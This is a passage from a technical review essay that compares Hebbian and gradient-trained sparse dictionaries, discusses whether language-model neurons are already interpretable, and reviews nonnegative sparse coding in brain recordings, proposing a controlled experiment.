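Plain NMF has trouble mainly because of the crossings. Take an image of one row and one column, with 15 lit pixels. If both true lines have the best weight, 8/9, the reconstruction is slightly too dark along the lines and much too bright at the crossing, and the squared error is 7/9. A full column and a row missing the crossing pixel would reconstruct the image perfectly. With 32 elements for 16 lines, NMF can include such incomplete lines, and Spratling found that many of its elements were lines with missing pixels. When brightness added up at the crossings, as it does in NMF's reconstructions, plain NMF mostly found the right parts.

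The network's advantage was clearest in the last version of the test, where each orientation had seven bars one pixel wide and one bar nine pixels wide, and horizontal bars were four times as common as vertical ones. A sparseness constraint on the dictionary favours elements of similar size, and a sparseness constraint on how often each element occurs favours elements of similar frequency. Spratling tried many combinations of the two constraints, but none found all the bars reliably. The better NMF variants matched the network on the standard lines and the two-pixel bars, so the network's better overall results are stronger evidence that it is robust than that Hebbian learning is generally superior.

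The network also isn't strictly local. The change in a connection depends on how far the pixel's activity exceeds the average of all pixels and how far the unit's activity exceeds the average of all units. The blocking mechanism also uses the weights that other units give to the same pixel. A brain could perhaps supply this information through extra connections, but the basic Hebbian rule doesn't use it.

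Negative input weights helped the network learn wide bars. If two units have learned neighbouring bars that touch, a third bar lying across the boundary activates both at half strength, so no separate unit learns that bar. In the full network, negative weights grow when this combination keeps recurring, until they suppress the two half-active units and a spare unit can learn the third bar. The version without negative weights did worse on this test and often missed the widest bars in the test with unequal bars. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) likewise attributes a plateau in a Hebbian network's performance to its restriction to excitatory connections, not to the Hebbian rule.

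This shows that more nonnegativity isn't always better for finding parts, even when the parts themselves are nonnegative. It doesn't contradict the case for nonnegative codes, because it concerns the input weights. These correspond to an SAE's encoder weights, which can also be negative.

Spratling also trained the network on the face photographs that Lee and Seung had used. Each unit learned the average of a different group of faces, so the network learned whole prototypes here, although it had found the parts of the bar images. He thinks these prototypes reflect what recurs in the photographs, while NMF's noses and mouths are arbitrary pieces that its constraints force on the data. The bars test gives this view some support, since NMF learned fragments of lines there. A reader could easily name the features in either description of the faces, but we can't determine from this experiment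 which one is correct because nobody knows the true components of the photographs.

### Edges and digits

Natural images are the most common test of Hebbian feature learning after the bars. Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) trace a line of sparse coding networks from Földiák's to later ones with spiking neurons, which communicate through brief pulses. All of them use learned inhibition to make their units less correlated. One of them, SAILnet (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011), keeps Földiák's rules for inhibition and thresholds and uses a form of Oja's rule for the input connections.

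SAILnet learned small round spots, short oriented edges and long edges from patches of natural images, a more varied set than Olshausen and Field's original algorithm produced. Simple cells in the visual cortex have a mix of preferences similar to SAILnet's. *A robust biologically plausible implementation of ICA-like learning* (Gerhard, Savin and Triesch, 2009) showed that a network with one set of local rules could learn oriented edges from natural images and also solve the bars problem.

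So Hebbian networks can learn the edge features for which sparse coding became famous, but edges are easy to learn from natural images, which makes this weaker evidence than it sounds. Even a single unit can learn an edge, without competition or a sparse population of active units, if its Hebbian rule is nonlinear. If each weight changes in proportion to the input times the cube of the unit's response, the weights move towards directions in which the average fourth power of the response is large. After whitening, the response has the same variance in every direction, say 1. A response that is always 1 or −1 has an average fourth power of 1. A response that is 3 or −3 in one ninth of cases and otherwise zero has the same variance, but its average fourth power is 9. The unit therefore tends to learn directions with rare, strong responses, which in natural images are edges.

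In this example the sparsity is in the data, and the learning rule only has to be sensitive to it. The response can be positive or negative, so nonnegativity isn't needed either.

Networks trained on handwritten digits learn different features. Krotov and Hopfield (2019) trained 2,000 hidden units on the MNIST digits with a rule that ranks the units by how strongly each image drives them. The rule moves the top unit's weights towards the image, moves one lower-ranked unit's weights slightly away from it, and leaves the others unchanged. Many of the resulting weights look like whole digits or mixtures of several digits, with positive and negative regions, and few look like single pen strokes. With a conventional classifier on top, the network misclassified about 1.5% of test images, roughly as many as a network of the same size trained entirely by backpropagation.

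The units learn whole digits because only the top-ranked unit learns to resemble each image. After training, the code is less like a choice of one prototype, because many units can respond to the same image. Whole digits are not unique to Hebbian learning, since the ReLU SAE that Costa and colleagues trained by gradient descent also learned them.

Hebbian networks have learned parts, edges or prototypes, depending on the data and the competition between neurons. Gradient descent has produced the same three kinds of features. But images of bars, landscapes and digits have an obvious visual structure that the activations of a language model lack.

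### A Hebbian autoencoder for a language model

In the most direct test so far, Kurdiukov and Razzhigaev (2025) trained a layer on the token embeddings of a small language model, using a winner-take-all Hebbian rule and anti-Hebbian competition instead of gradients. Their workshop paper, *Hebbian Sparse Autoencoder*, describes this as the first use of Hebbian learning in SAEs for interpreting language models. The units became highly selective for certain features of the embeddings, but the layer reconstructed its data less accurately than an SAE trained by backpropagation.

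Their explanation is that Hebbian updates approximately reduce the reconstruction error of an SAE with tied weights, in which each unit uses its dictionary element as its input weights. They argue that anti-Hebbian updates act like a penalty that keeps the code sparse and the features distinct.

The first half of this explanation is easy to check for one active unit. If its weights are w and its activity is c = w · x, a gradient step on the squared error changes w in proportion to

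c · (x − c · w) + c · (1 − ‖w‖²) · x

The first term is Oja's rule. The second comes from the unit's role as an encoder and is zero when w has length 1. So when only one unit is active and its w has length 1, Hebbian learning and backpropagation make the same update. When several units are active, the updates differ because backpropagation uses the error in their combined reconstruction.

Kurdiukov and Razzhigaev attribute the worse reconstruction to such approximations, and the conference abstract of *Hebbian Sparse Autoencoder* adds that the Hebbian "regularization" was tuned by hand. A simpler possible cause is that the Hebbian layer used fewer active units per token than the ordinary SAE, which would make its reconstruction less accurate even with an equally good dictionary. A fair comparison has to use the same number of active units per token in both.

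The abstract calls the learned representations interpretable but reports no interpretability score, random baseline, model name or dictionary size. The paper does establish the more modest result that local rules can produce selective units on data from a language model.

Token embeddings are also an unusually easy target. A transformer starts with these vectors, and a token has the same vector wherever it occurs. For GPT-2 small, the whole dataset would be 50,257 points, one per token in its vocabulary. Tokens with related meanings or spellings tend to lie close together, so even k-means clustering would probably find groups such as weekdays or surnames. A reader can name such a group from a short list of its words.

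In a middle layer, the same word has a different vector in every context, and a feature may have to recognize a legal argument, or a sentence that is about to end, across many different words. In the tests on random networks, features that respond to one or a few tokens could look interpretable even though the network had learned nothing. Selectivity on token embeddings is therefore weak evidence about whether Hebbian learning could find the more abstract features for which researchers value SAEs.

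### Hebbian updates while a model reads

The Dragon Hatchling, a language model from the company Pathway, uses Hebbian learning in a different place. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025, *The Dragon Hatchling*) built it from a large population of artificial neurons whose activity can't be negative. They report that it rivals models with GPT-2's architecture on language and translation tasks when both have the same number of parameters (10 million to 1 billion) and the same training data.

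The model has two kinds of connections. Its permanent weights come from training by backpropagation and stay fixed when the model is in use. A second set of connections, which the paper calls synapses, starts afresh with each text and serves as the model's short-term memory. If neuron i in one layer is active with strength yᵢ and neuron j in the next layer with strength xⱼ, the synapse between them changes by

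Δσᵢⱼ = yᵢ · xⱼ

This is the basic Hebbian rule without a learning rate, but with gradual fading and an adjustment for position in the text. It also has the form of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism by which transformers use earlier tokens. The practical version of the model replaces the full table of synapses with a compressed memory, from which Kosowski and colleagues reconstruct the table for analysis.

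A search for synapses with a single meaning, in a model trained on translated debates of the European Parliament, found one that strengthened at mentions of currencies and another at mentions of countries. The currency synapse reacted to both "British Pound" and "livre sterling", so it isn't tied to one word or language. It was tested on 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics without currencies, all written by ChatGPT. In 95% of all possible pairs of a currency sentence and a politics sentence, the currency sentence produced the higher synapse value.

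This is too strong to be a coincidence, but Kosowski and colleagues found these synapses by searching for ones that separate sentences with a concept from sentences without it. They probably had a huge number to choose from, since a 24-million-parameter model described elsewhere in the paper has 8,192 neurons in each of its four attention heads, or about 67 million possible synapses per head. The result shows that some synapses track a concept, but not that a typical synapse has a meaning anyone could name.

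The test also uses only political sentences as a contrast. A synapse that responded to currencies, football scores and recipes would still pass, provided the political sentences contained no football or recipes. Showing that a synapse has a single meaning requires checking everything else that activates it, which automated interpretability scores are meant to do using samples of ordinary text.

Even if most synapses had clear meanings, Hebbian learning wouldn't be the reason. The update only records that two neurons were active together, and backpropagation has already determined what those neurons respond to. Kosowski and colleagues attribute the synapses' selectivity to the neurons' sparse activity. If two neurons fire independently, each on 5% of tokens, they fire together on only 0.25%, so a synapse can easily be more selective than either of its neurons.

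Kosowski and colleagues also tried a weaker form of training, which kept backpropagation within each step but stopped error signals from travelling back through the short-term memory to earlier tokens. The model could still predict language to some extent, but it could no longer match concepts between languages. Its loss on English rose to between 0.75 and 1.05, whereas a fully trained model's loss is about 0.35 when it translates into English and about 0.65 when it ignores the source sentence. This too suggests that the matching between languages that makes the currency synapse impressive depends on the part of training least like Hebbian learning, although they hadn't optimized the model for the weaker method.

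The neurons' activity is more relevant to nonnegativity than to the learning rule. About 5% of neurons were active at a time, although Kosowski and colleagues did not force the activity to be sparser during training. In a separate model trained to memorize random eight-letter words, 4.0% to 7.5% of second-layer neurons were active when a word was new, and about 2.5% when it was repeated. Nonnegative activity and gradient descent were apparently enough to make the code sparse in this architecture, but without a signed version for comparison, it is unclear how much of the sparsity is due to nonnegativity.

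### Training without a global error signal

In July 2026, Tang, Qi and colleagues published *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, which comes closest to giving locally learned features an interpretability score. They trained a small three-layer network on the activations of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Each layer has its own objective, and no error signal passes between layers.

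The inputs are sums of two image vectors. A layer should respond strongly if both images belong to the same broad category, such as dogs, and weakly if they don't. It measures its response by the average squared activity of its units. Although Tang, Qi and colleagues don't present the method as Hebbian, working out the gradient for an active unit k gives

ΔWₖᵢ = η · s · xᵢ · yₖ

where s is positive for matching pairs and negative for the others. This is the basic Hebbian rule for matching pairs and its reverse for mismatched ones, multiplied by a number that is the same for the whole layer. To compute s, the layer needs its total activity and the category labels, so the method is local except for one shared signal, but it isn't unsupervised.

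For each unit, a language model captioned the 20 images that activated the unit most and described in one sentence what they had in common. Two language models then judged from the captions whether the description fitted each image. On average, one judged that it fitted 83% of the images, and the other 82%. First-layer units responded to concrete things such as eggnog. One unit in the second layer responded to chains, padlocks and necklaces, and one in the third responded to water in the background.

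These scores are hard to compare with those of SAEs. Tang, Qi and colleagues scored 430 units that they had chosen because their top images resembled each other. The judges read captions, not the images themselves, and one judge was the model that had written both the captions and the description. All the captions came from the 20 images used to write the description, and none came from images on which the unit was inactive, so a description as vague as "an outdoor scene" could score perfectly. The study includes neither an SAE nor a network with random weights, and random directions in CLIP's activations might well get respectable scores under the same procedure. The network also has separate units for each category, which helps make them selective whatever the learning rule.

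The claim that the units become more abstract with depth is based on examples. Because the method has no sparsity constraint and relies on labels, its success would be evidence for a different way of learning nameable features than the one SAEs use.

No published study appears to have given automated interpretability scores to features learned from language model activations by unsupervised Hebbian rules, or to have compared such features with random baselines. We therefore don't yet know whether Hebbian learning yields the same interpretable features as an SAE, although researchers could readily run the experiment.

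Deng and Zhang write in *Rethinking Hebbian Principle* that all current methods of this kind don't scale to deeper networks and need very wide layers to make up for it. Neither weakness is much of an obstacle here, since an SAE is a single wide layer.

### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment should use activations from a middle layer of a language model, where features can't simply be single words. It needs at least five dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same tokens:

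- a TopK SAE trained by gradient descent, with tied weights
- a second such SAE with a different random start
- a Hebbian network with the same k, in which the k most strongly driven units learn and inhibit one another
- the same network with fixed random input weights, in which only the thresholds and the inhibition can change
- k-means clusters, to check whether the Hebbian network has learned anything beyond prototypes

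The networks being compared need the same k, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from a difference in sparsity. Földiák's rule for adjusting thresholds would push every unit towards the same firing rate, but some SAE features fire thousands of times as often as others. A rule that only revives units that have stopped firing would distort the features less.

An automated interpretability method would then score a random sample of each dictionary's features, using text that includes places where they fire weakly or not at all. If the Hebbian features score about as well as the SAE's and clearly better than those with random input weights, gradient descent isn't necessary for features to look interpretable. If the random features score just as well, the test can't separate the effect of learning from that of selection, so the scores aren't evidence about either learning rule.

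High scores wouldn't show that the two methods find the same features. To test that, the experiment should compare the overlap between the Hebbian dictionary and the first SAE with the overlap between the two SAEs, which was only 30% to 42% in Paulo and Belrose's tests. A Hebbian network that shared a third of its features with an SAE might therefore agree with it about as well as another SAE would. Good scores with an overlap close to zero would mean that sparse nonnegative codes lead to many kinds of nameable features and that the learning rule helps determine which ones appear.

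Experiments should also test the same dictionaries on artificial data whose known features vary in frequency and include nested pairs like "dog" and "labrador". Dorrell's argument predicts that any method that minimizes the SAE loss will show absorption, where the general "dog" unit stays off for labradors. A Hebbian network that kept its "dog" unit active on labradors would be minimizing a different objective. That behavior could be an improvement for readers who want the unit to respond to all dogs.

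## Observations: single neurons in language models and brains

How neurons in a language model or a brain respond doesn't depend on any dictionary later fitted to them. If these neurons are already easy to name, the constraints on an SAE can't be the whole reason its features are easy to name.

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues concluded in 2023 that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because so many are polysemantic. Their examples included the neuron that responds to citations and Korean text, and one in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. On their 14-point scale, the median neuron in their small language model scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

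### Reading each sign separately

Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that this view was mistaken. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the early examples of mixed neurons. The new evidence comes mainly from language models such as Qwen3-32B, whose neurons differ from older ones. The activation of such a neuron is

a = SiLU(g) · u

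where g, the gate, and u are two different weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values between −0.28 and 0. With g = 3 and u = −2, the activation is about −5.7. With g = −3 and the same u, it is only about 0.3. The neuron is therefore nearly silent when the gate is closed, but when the gate is open it can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

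Cammarata calls a neuron's two signs its poles and examines them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and about 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron activates most strongly on text about the Titanic and more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated until Cammarata noticed that the next word was "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it only looked at earlier words. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalization and counts the result as one job with offshoots, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might well count two.

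Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the thresholds and treats it as a rough indication. In smaller samples examined more closely, with only strong activations counted, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, which is a weaker property than having a single function.

Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to MIT Technology Review, as summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026). That may be right, but almost any two things have something in common, so a description found after the fact needs to be tested on new images. If the V shape is the explanation, V shapes without cats or cars should activate the neuron, and cats photographed from behind should not. According to the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

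Cammarata also disputes that superposition explains the uninterpretable neurons in Inception v1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% were after architectural changes that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata then trained the improved network at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. This looks like feature splitting without an SAE, which supports the suggestion from the semi-NMF experiments that splitting partly reflects how a network organizes its concepts.

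### How much of the clarity comes from the sign

Separating the poles changes nothing in the network. If w is the fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream when its activation is 1, then

a · w = max(0, a) · w + max(0, −a) · (−w)

so one signed neuron is equivalent to two nonnegative units with opposite dictionary elements.

An SAE feature has only one side to describe, so if a neuron's description has to cover both positive and negative activations, the comparison favors the SAE even if the SAE revealed nothing new. The audit of signed SAE features suggests that this advantage could be large, because the features' two sides were about as unrelated as random pairs. Some of the clarity credited to SAEs may therefore come from one-sided activation that was already present in the network, and that a reader could have found by sorting each neuron's examples by sign.

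But two-sided activations can't explain the early results, because Inception v1 and the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied both have ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative. These neurons still looked like mixtures, so nonnegative activations aren't enough to make a neuron interpretable. SAE features from the same layer of the language model were much easier to interpret.

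The 90% figure also counts each pole of a neuron separately. A neuron that detects legal terms at one pole and cooking at the other adds two successes, though most people would call it polysemantic. To measure the effect of the sign, someone would have to score the same neurons both whole and by pole, and do the same for random directions. Without the random directions, even a high score for the poles is hard to interpret, since SAE features from networks with random weights also looked interpretable in Heap and colleagues' tests.

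### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to a model's output. It found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. It helps the model produce "John" in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see software security and the Bible and call the neuron polysemantic. An existing automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. The sign matters here too, because the neuron's activations are always negative when the gate is open. It therefore promotes "John" by adding −w, and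 someone who interpreted w instead would get the wrong answer.

This result doesn't contradict what Bricken and colleagues observed. They asked whether the inputs that activate a neuron have anything in common, and the inputs that activate the John neuron still don't. Automated interpretability scores for SAE features also depend on when a feature fires. Shone and Dunlap's 1% concerns what a neuron adds, so it isn't comparable with those scores or with Cammarata's 90%.

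The claim is also limited to contributions a neuron makes "at once". A neuron that adds w in one context and −w in another never adds both together, so it isn't counted even if the two contributions are unrelated. A neuron that promotes one word is simple in a rather shallow sense, because the two Johns share only their name.

Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained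 on labeled examples.

### How many neurons a model needs

A sparse coding explanation also requires that few neurons matter at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of the influence came from activations above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

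Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because even a description as broad as "legal documents" would separate a contract from most random passages. A stricter test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron that is occasionally used for "Tornado".

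*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extends the sparsity test to 23 open models, again allowing loss to rise by at most 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary models, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, or about 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers. SAEs typically describe a layer with dozens or hundreds of active features, though they lose more of the information. Even if every neuron had a clear name, a reader would have to go through far more names than with an SAE.

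The router may also account for some of the apparent clarity. In two mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by k-means instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai didn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. The concern doesn't apply to Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, because that model has no router.

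### Nonnegative sparse coding in brains

Neurons in brains can't have negative firing rates, and neuroscientists generally think that the connections between them learn from local signals. If nonnegative sparse coding describes brains as well as language models, it must be possible to learn such a code without backpropagation. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler, Rounds et al., 2019) reviews the evidence on whether it describes brains. In the models the paper discusses, the dictionary usually has far fewer elements than the data have dimensions, whereas SAE dictionaries have more elements than dimensions.

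MSTd is an area of the macaque brain that responds to the large patterns of motion an animal sees as it moves. Beyeler and colleagues simulated 9,000 neurons in the area that supplies MSTd's input and applied NMF with 64 elements to the simulated activity. They then treated each element as the input weights of a model neuron and tested these model neurons as an experimenter would test real ones.

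The model neurons preferred many of the same directions of movement as recorded neurons, including a surplus that preferred sideways travel. They also resembled the recorded population in how many neurons carried information about the direction of travel, eye movement, or both. The model predicted the direction of travel best when its number of elements was in the range where its neurons looked most like real ones. This is fairly strong evidence, because NMF was fitted to simulated input and not to the recordings it was compared with. *Modeling optic flow tuning in MSTd with convolutional neural networks*, a later comparison, also describes the model as successful for many properties of these neurons.

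However, these neurons are hard to name. Most help encode several variables, and a typical one responds to a complicated mixture of forward movement and rotation in part of the visual field. Beyeler and colleagues call the code parts-based because its elements only add and each covers a subset of the possible motions. A nonnegative sparse code can therefore describe a brain area well even when individual neurons don't represent single concepts.

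The other case is the retrosplenial cortex of rats, an area involved in navigation. The recordings came from rats running along a W-shaped track placed at two locations in a room. Beyeler and colleagues represented each rat's position, head direction and speed with 417 input neurons, 390 of them for position, and applied NMF with a sparsity constraint and 30 elements. The model neurons fell into three groups, in proportions very similar to those in the recordings. Some responded to turns at a particular point on the route, some to turns anywhere, and some had complex patterns unrelated to turning. The last group is broadly defined, so a match there is weaker evidence.

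They compared this with a network of 600 spiking neurons that learned by a local rule. The network's connections grew stronger or weaker depending on the relative timing of spikes at their two ends, and a second mechanism kept each neuron's overall activity stable. Earlier work had proved that a rule of this kind can approximate NMF. The network produced similar groups of neurons, and its population activity also distinguished the two positions of the track.

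NMF and the local rule both produced results that resembled the recordings, even though standard NMF updates aren't local, so the resemblance doesn't show which of them, if either, the brain uses. The spiking network is also weaker evidence than the MSTd model, because its developers used an evolutionary search to fit the parameters of its learning rule to the recordings. The network shows that local learning can produce such neurons, but researchers would have to observe how connections change while rats learn to find out whether local learning produces them in rats.

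In the salamander retina, unlike the other cases, the learned components can be checked against known ones. The review describes work by Liu and colleagues, who collected the images that made one output cell of the retina fire and factorized them. They required the code to be nonnegative but let the dictionary entries take either sign, as in semi-NMF and SAEs. Some of the resulting dictionary elements were small spots, and simultaneous recordings confirmed that these corresponded to individual bipolar cells, which feed the output cell. So the sign constraints of an SAE can be enough to find true components in real data, at least where the components are few and each occupies its own small region.

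### Exceptions, baselines and selection

Beyeler and colleagues don't claim that nonnegative sparse coding applies everywhere. Neurons in the motor cortex tend to be active during most movements, and those in the prefrontal cortex typically carry several signals at once. Even in the primary visual cortex (V1), where sparse coding had its first success, the recorded activity of more than 10,000 mouse neurons had many more dimensions than we would expect from an economical code. They also warn that sparse activity doesn't imply sparse coding, since neurons may be quiet for other reasons.

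A nonnegative firing rate also doesn't guarantee a one-sided neuron. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied macaque V1 and V4, a later visual area. Many neurons fired at a moderate rate when the animal saw only a grey screen. One kind of image pattern raised this rate and a different kind lowered it. Between these extremes, the response varied roughly in proportion to an image's similarity to each pattern. Such a neuron's firing rate represents a signed quantity plus an offset, as in Whittington and colleagues' theory of energy use. As with a neuron in Qwen3-32B, a researcher who looks only at what excites it misses half of what it responds to.

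These findings depend on which neurons the researchers kept. Karantzas and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each neuron's responses and excluded the neurons it predicted poorly, which left 98% of the V1 neurons but only 52% of those in V4. They then concentrated on neurons with graded responses, so "many neurons" refers to a selected group. In the retina, factorizations with 20 elements produced noise-like patterns as well as the compact spots that matched bipolar cells.

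Selection is an even bigger concern in language models because they have so many neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, so even if only 1% were clear, a writer could choose examples from 16,000 of them. The Titanic and John neurons show that clear neurons exist, but estimating how common they are requires random samples, judged by people who don't know which examples come from neurons and which from random directions. So far, Cammarata's 90% rests on preliminary audits by proponents of the idea, and inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test it.
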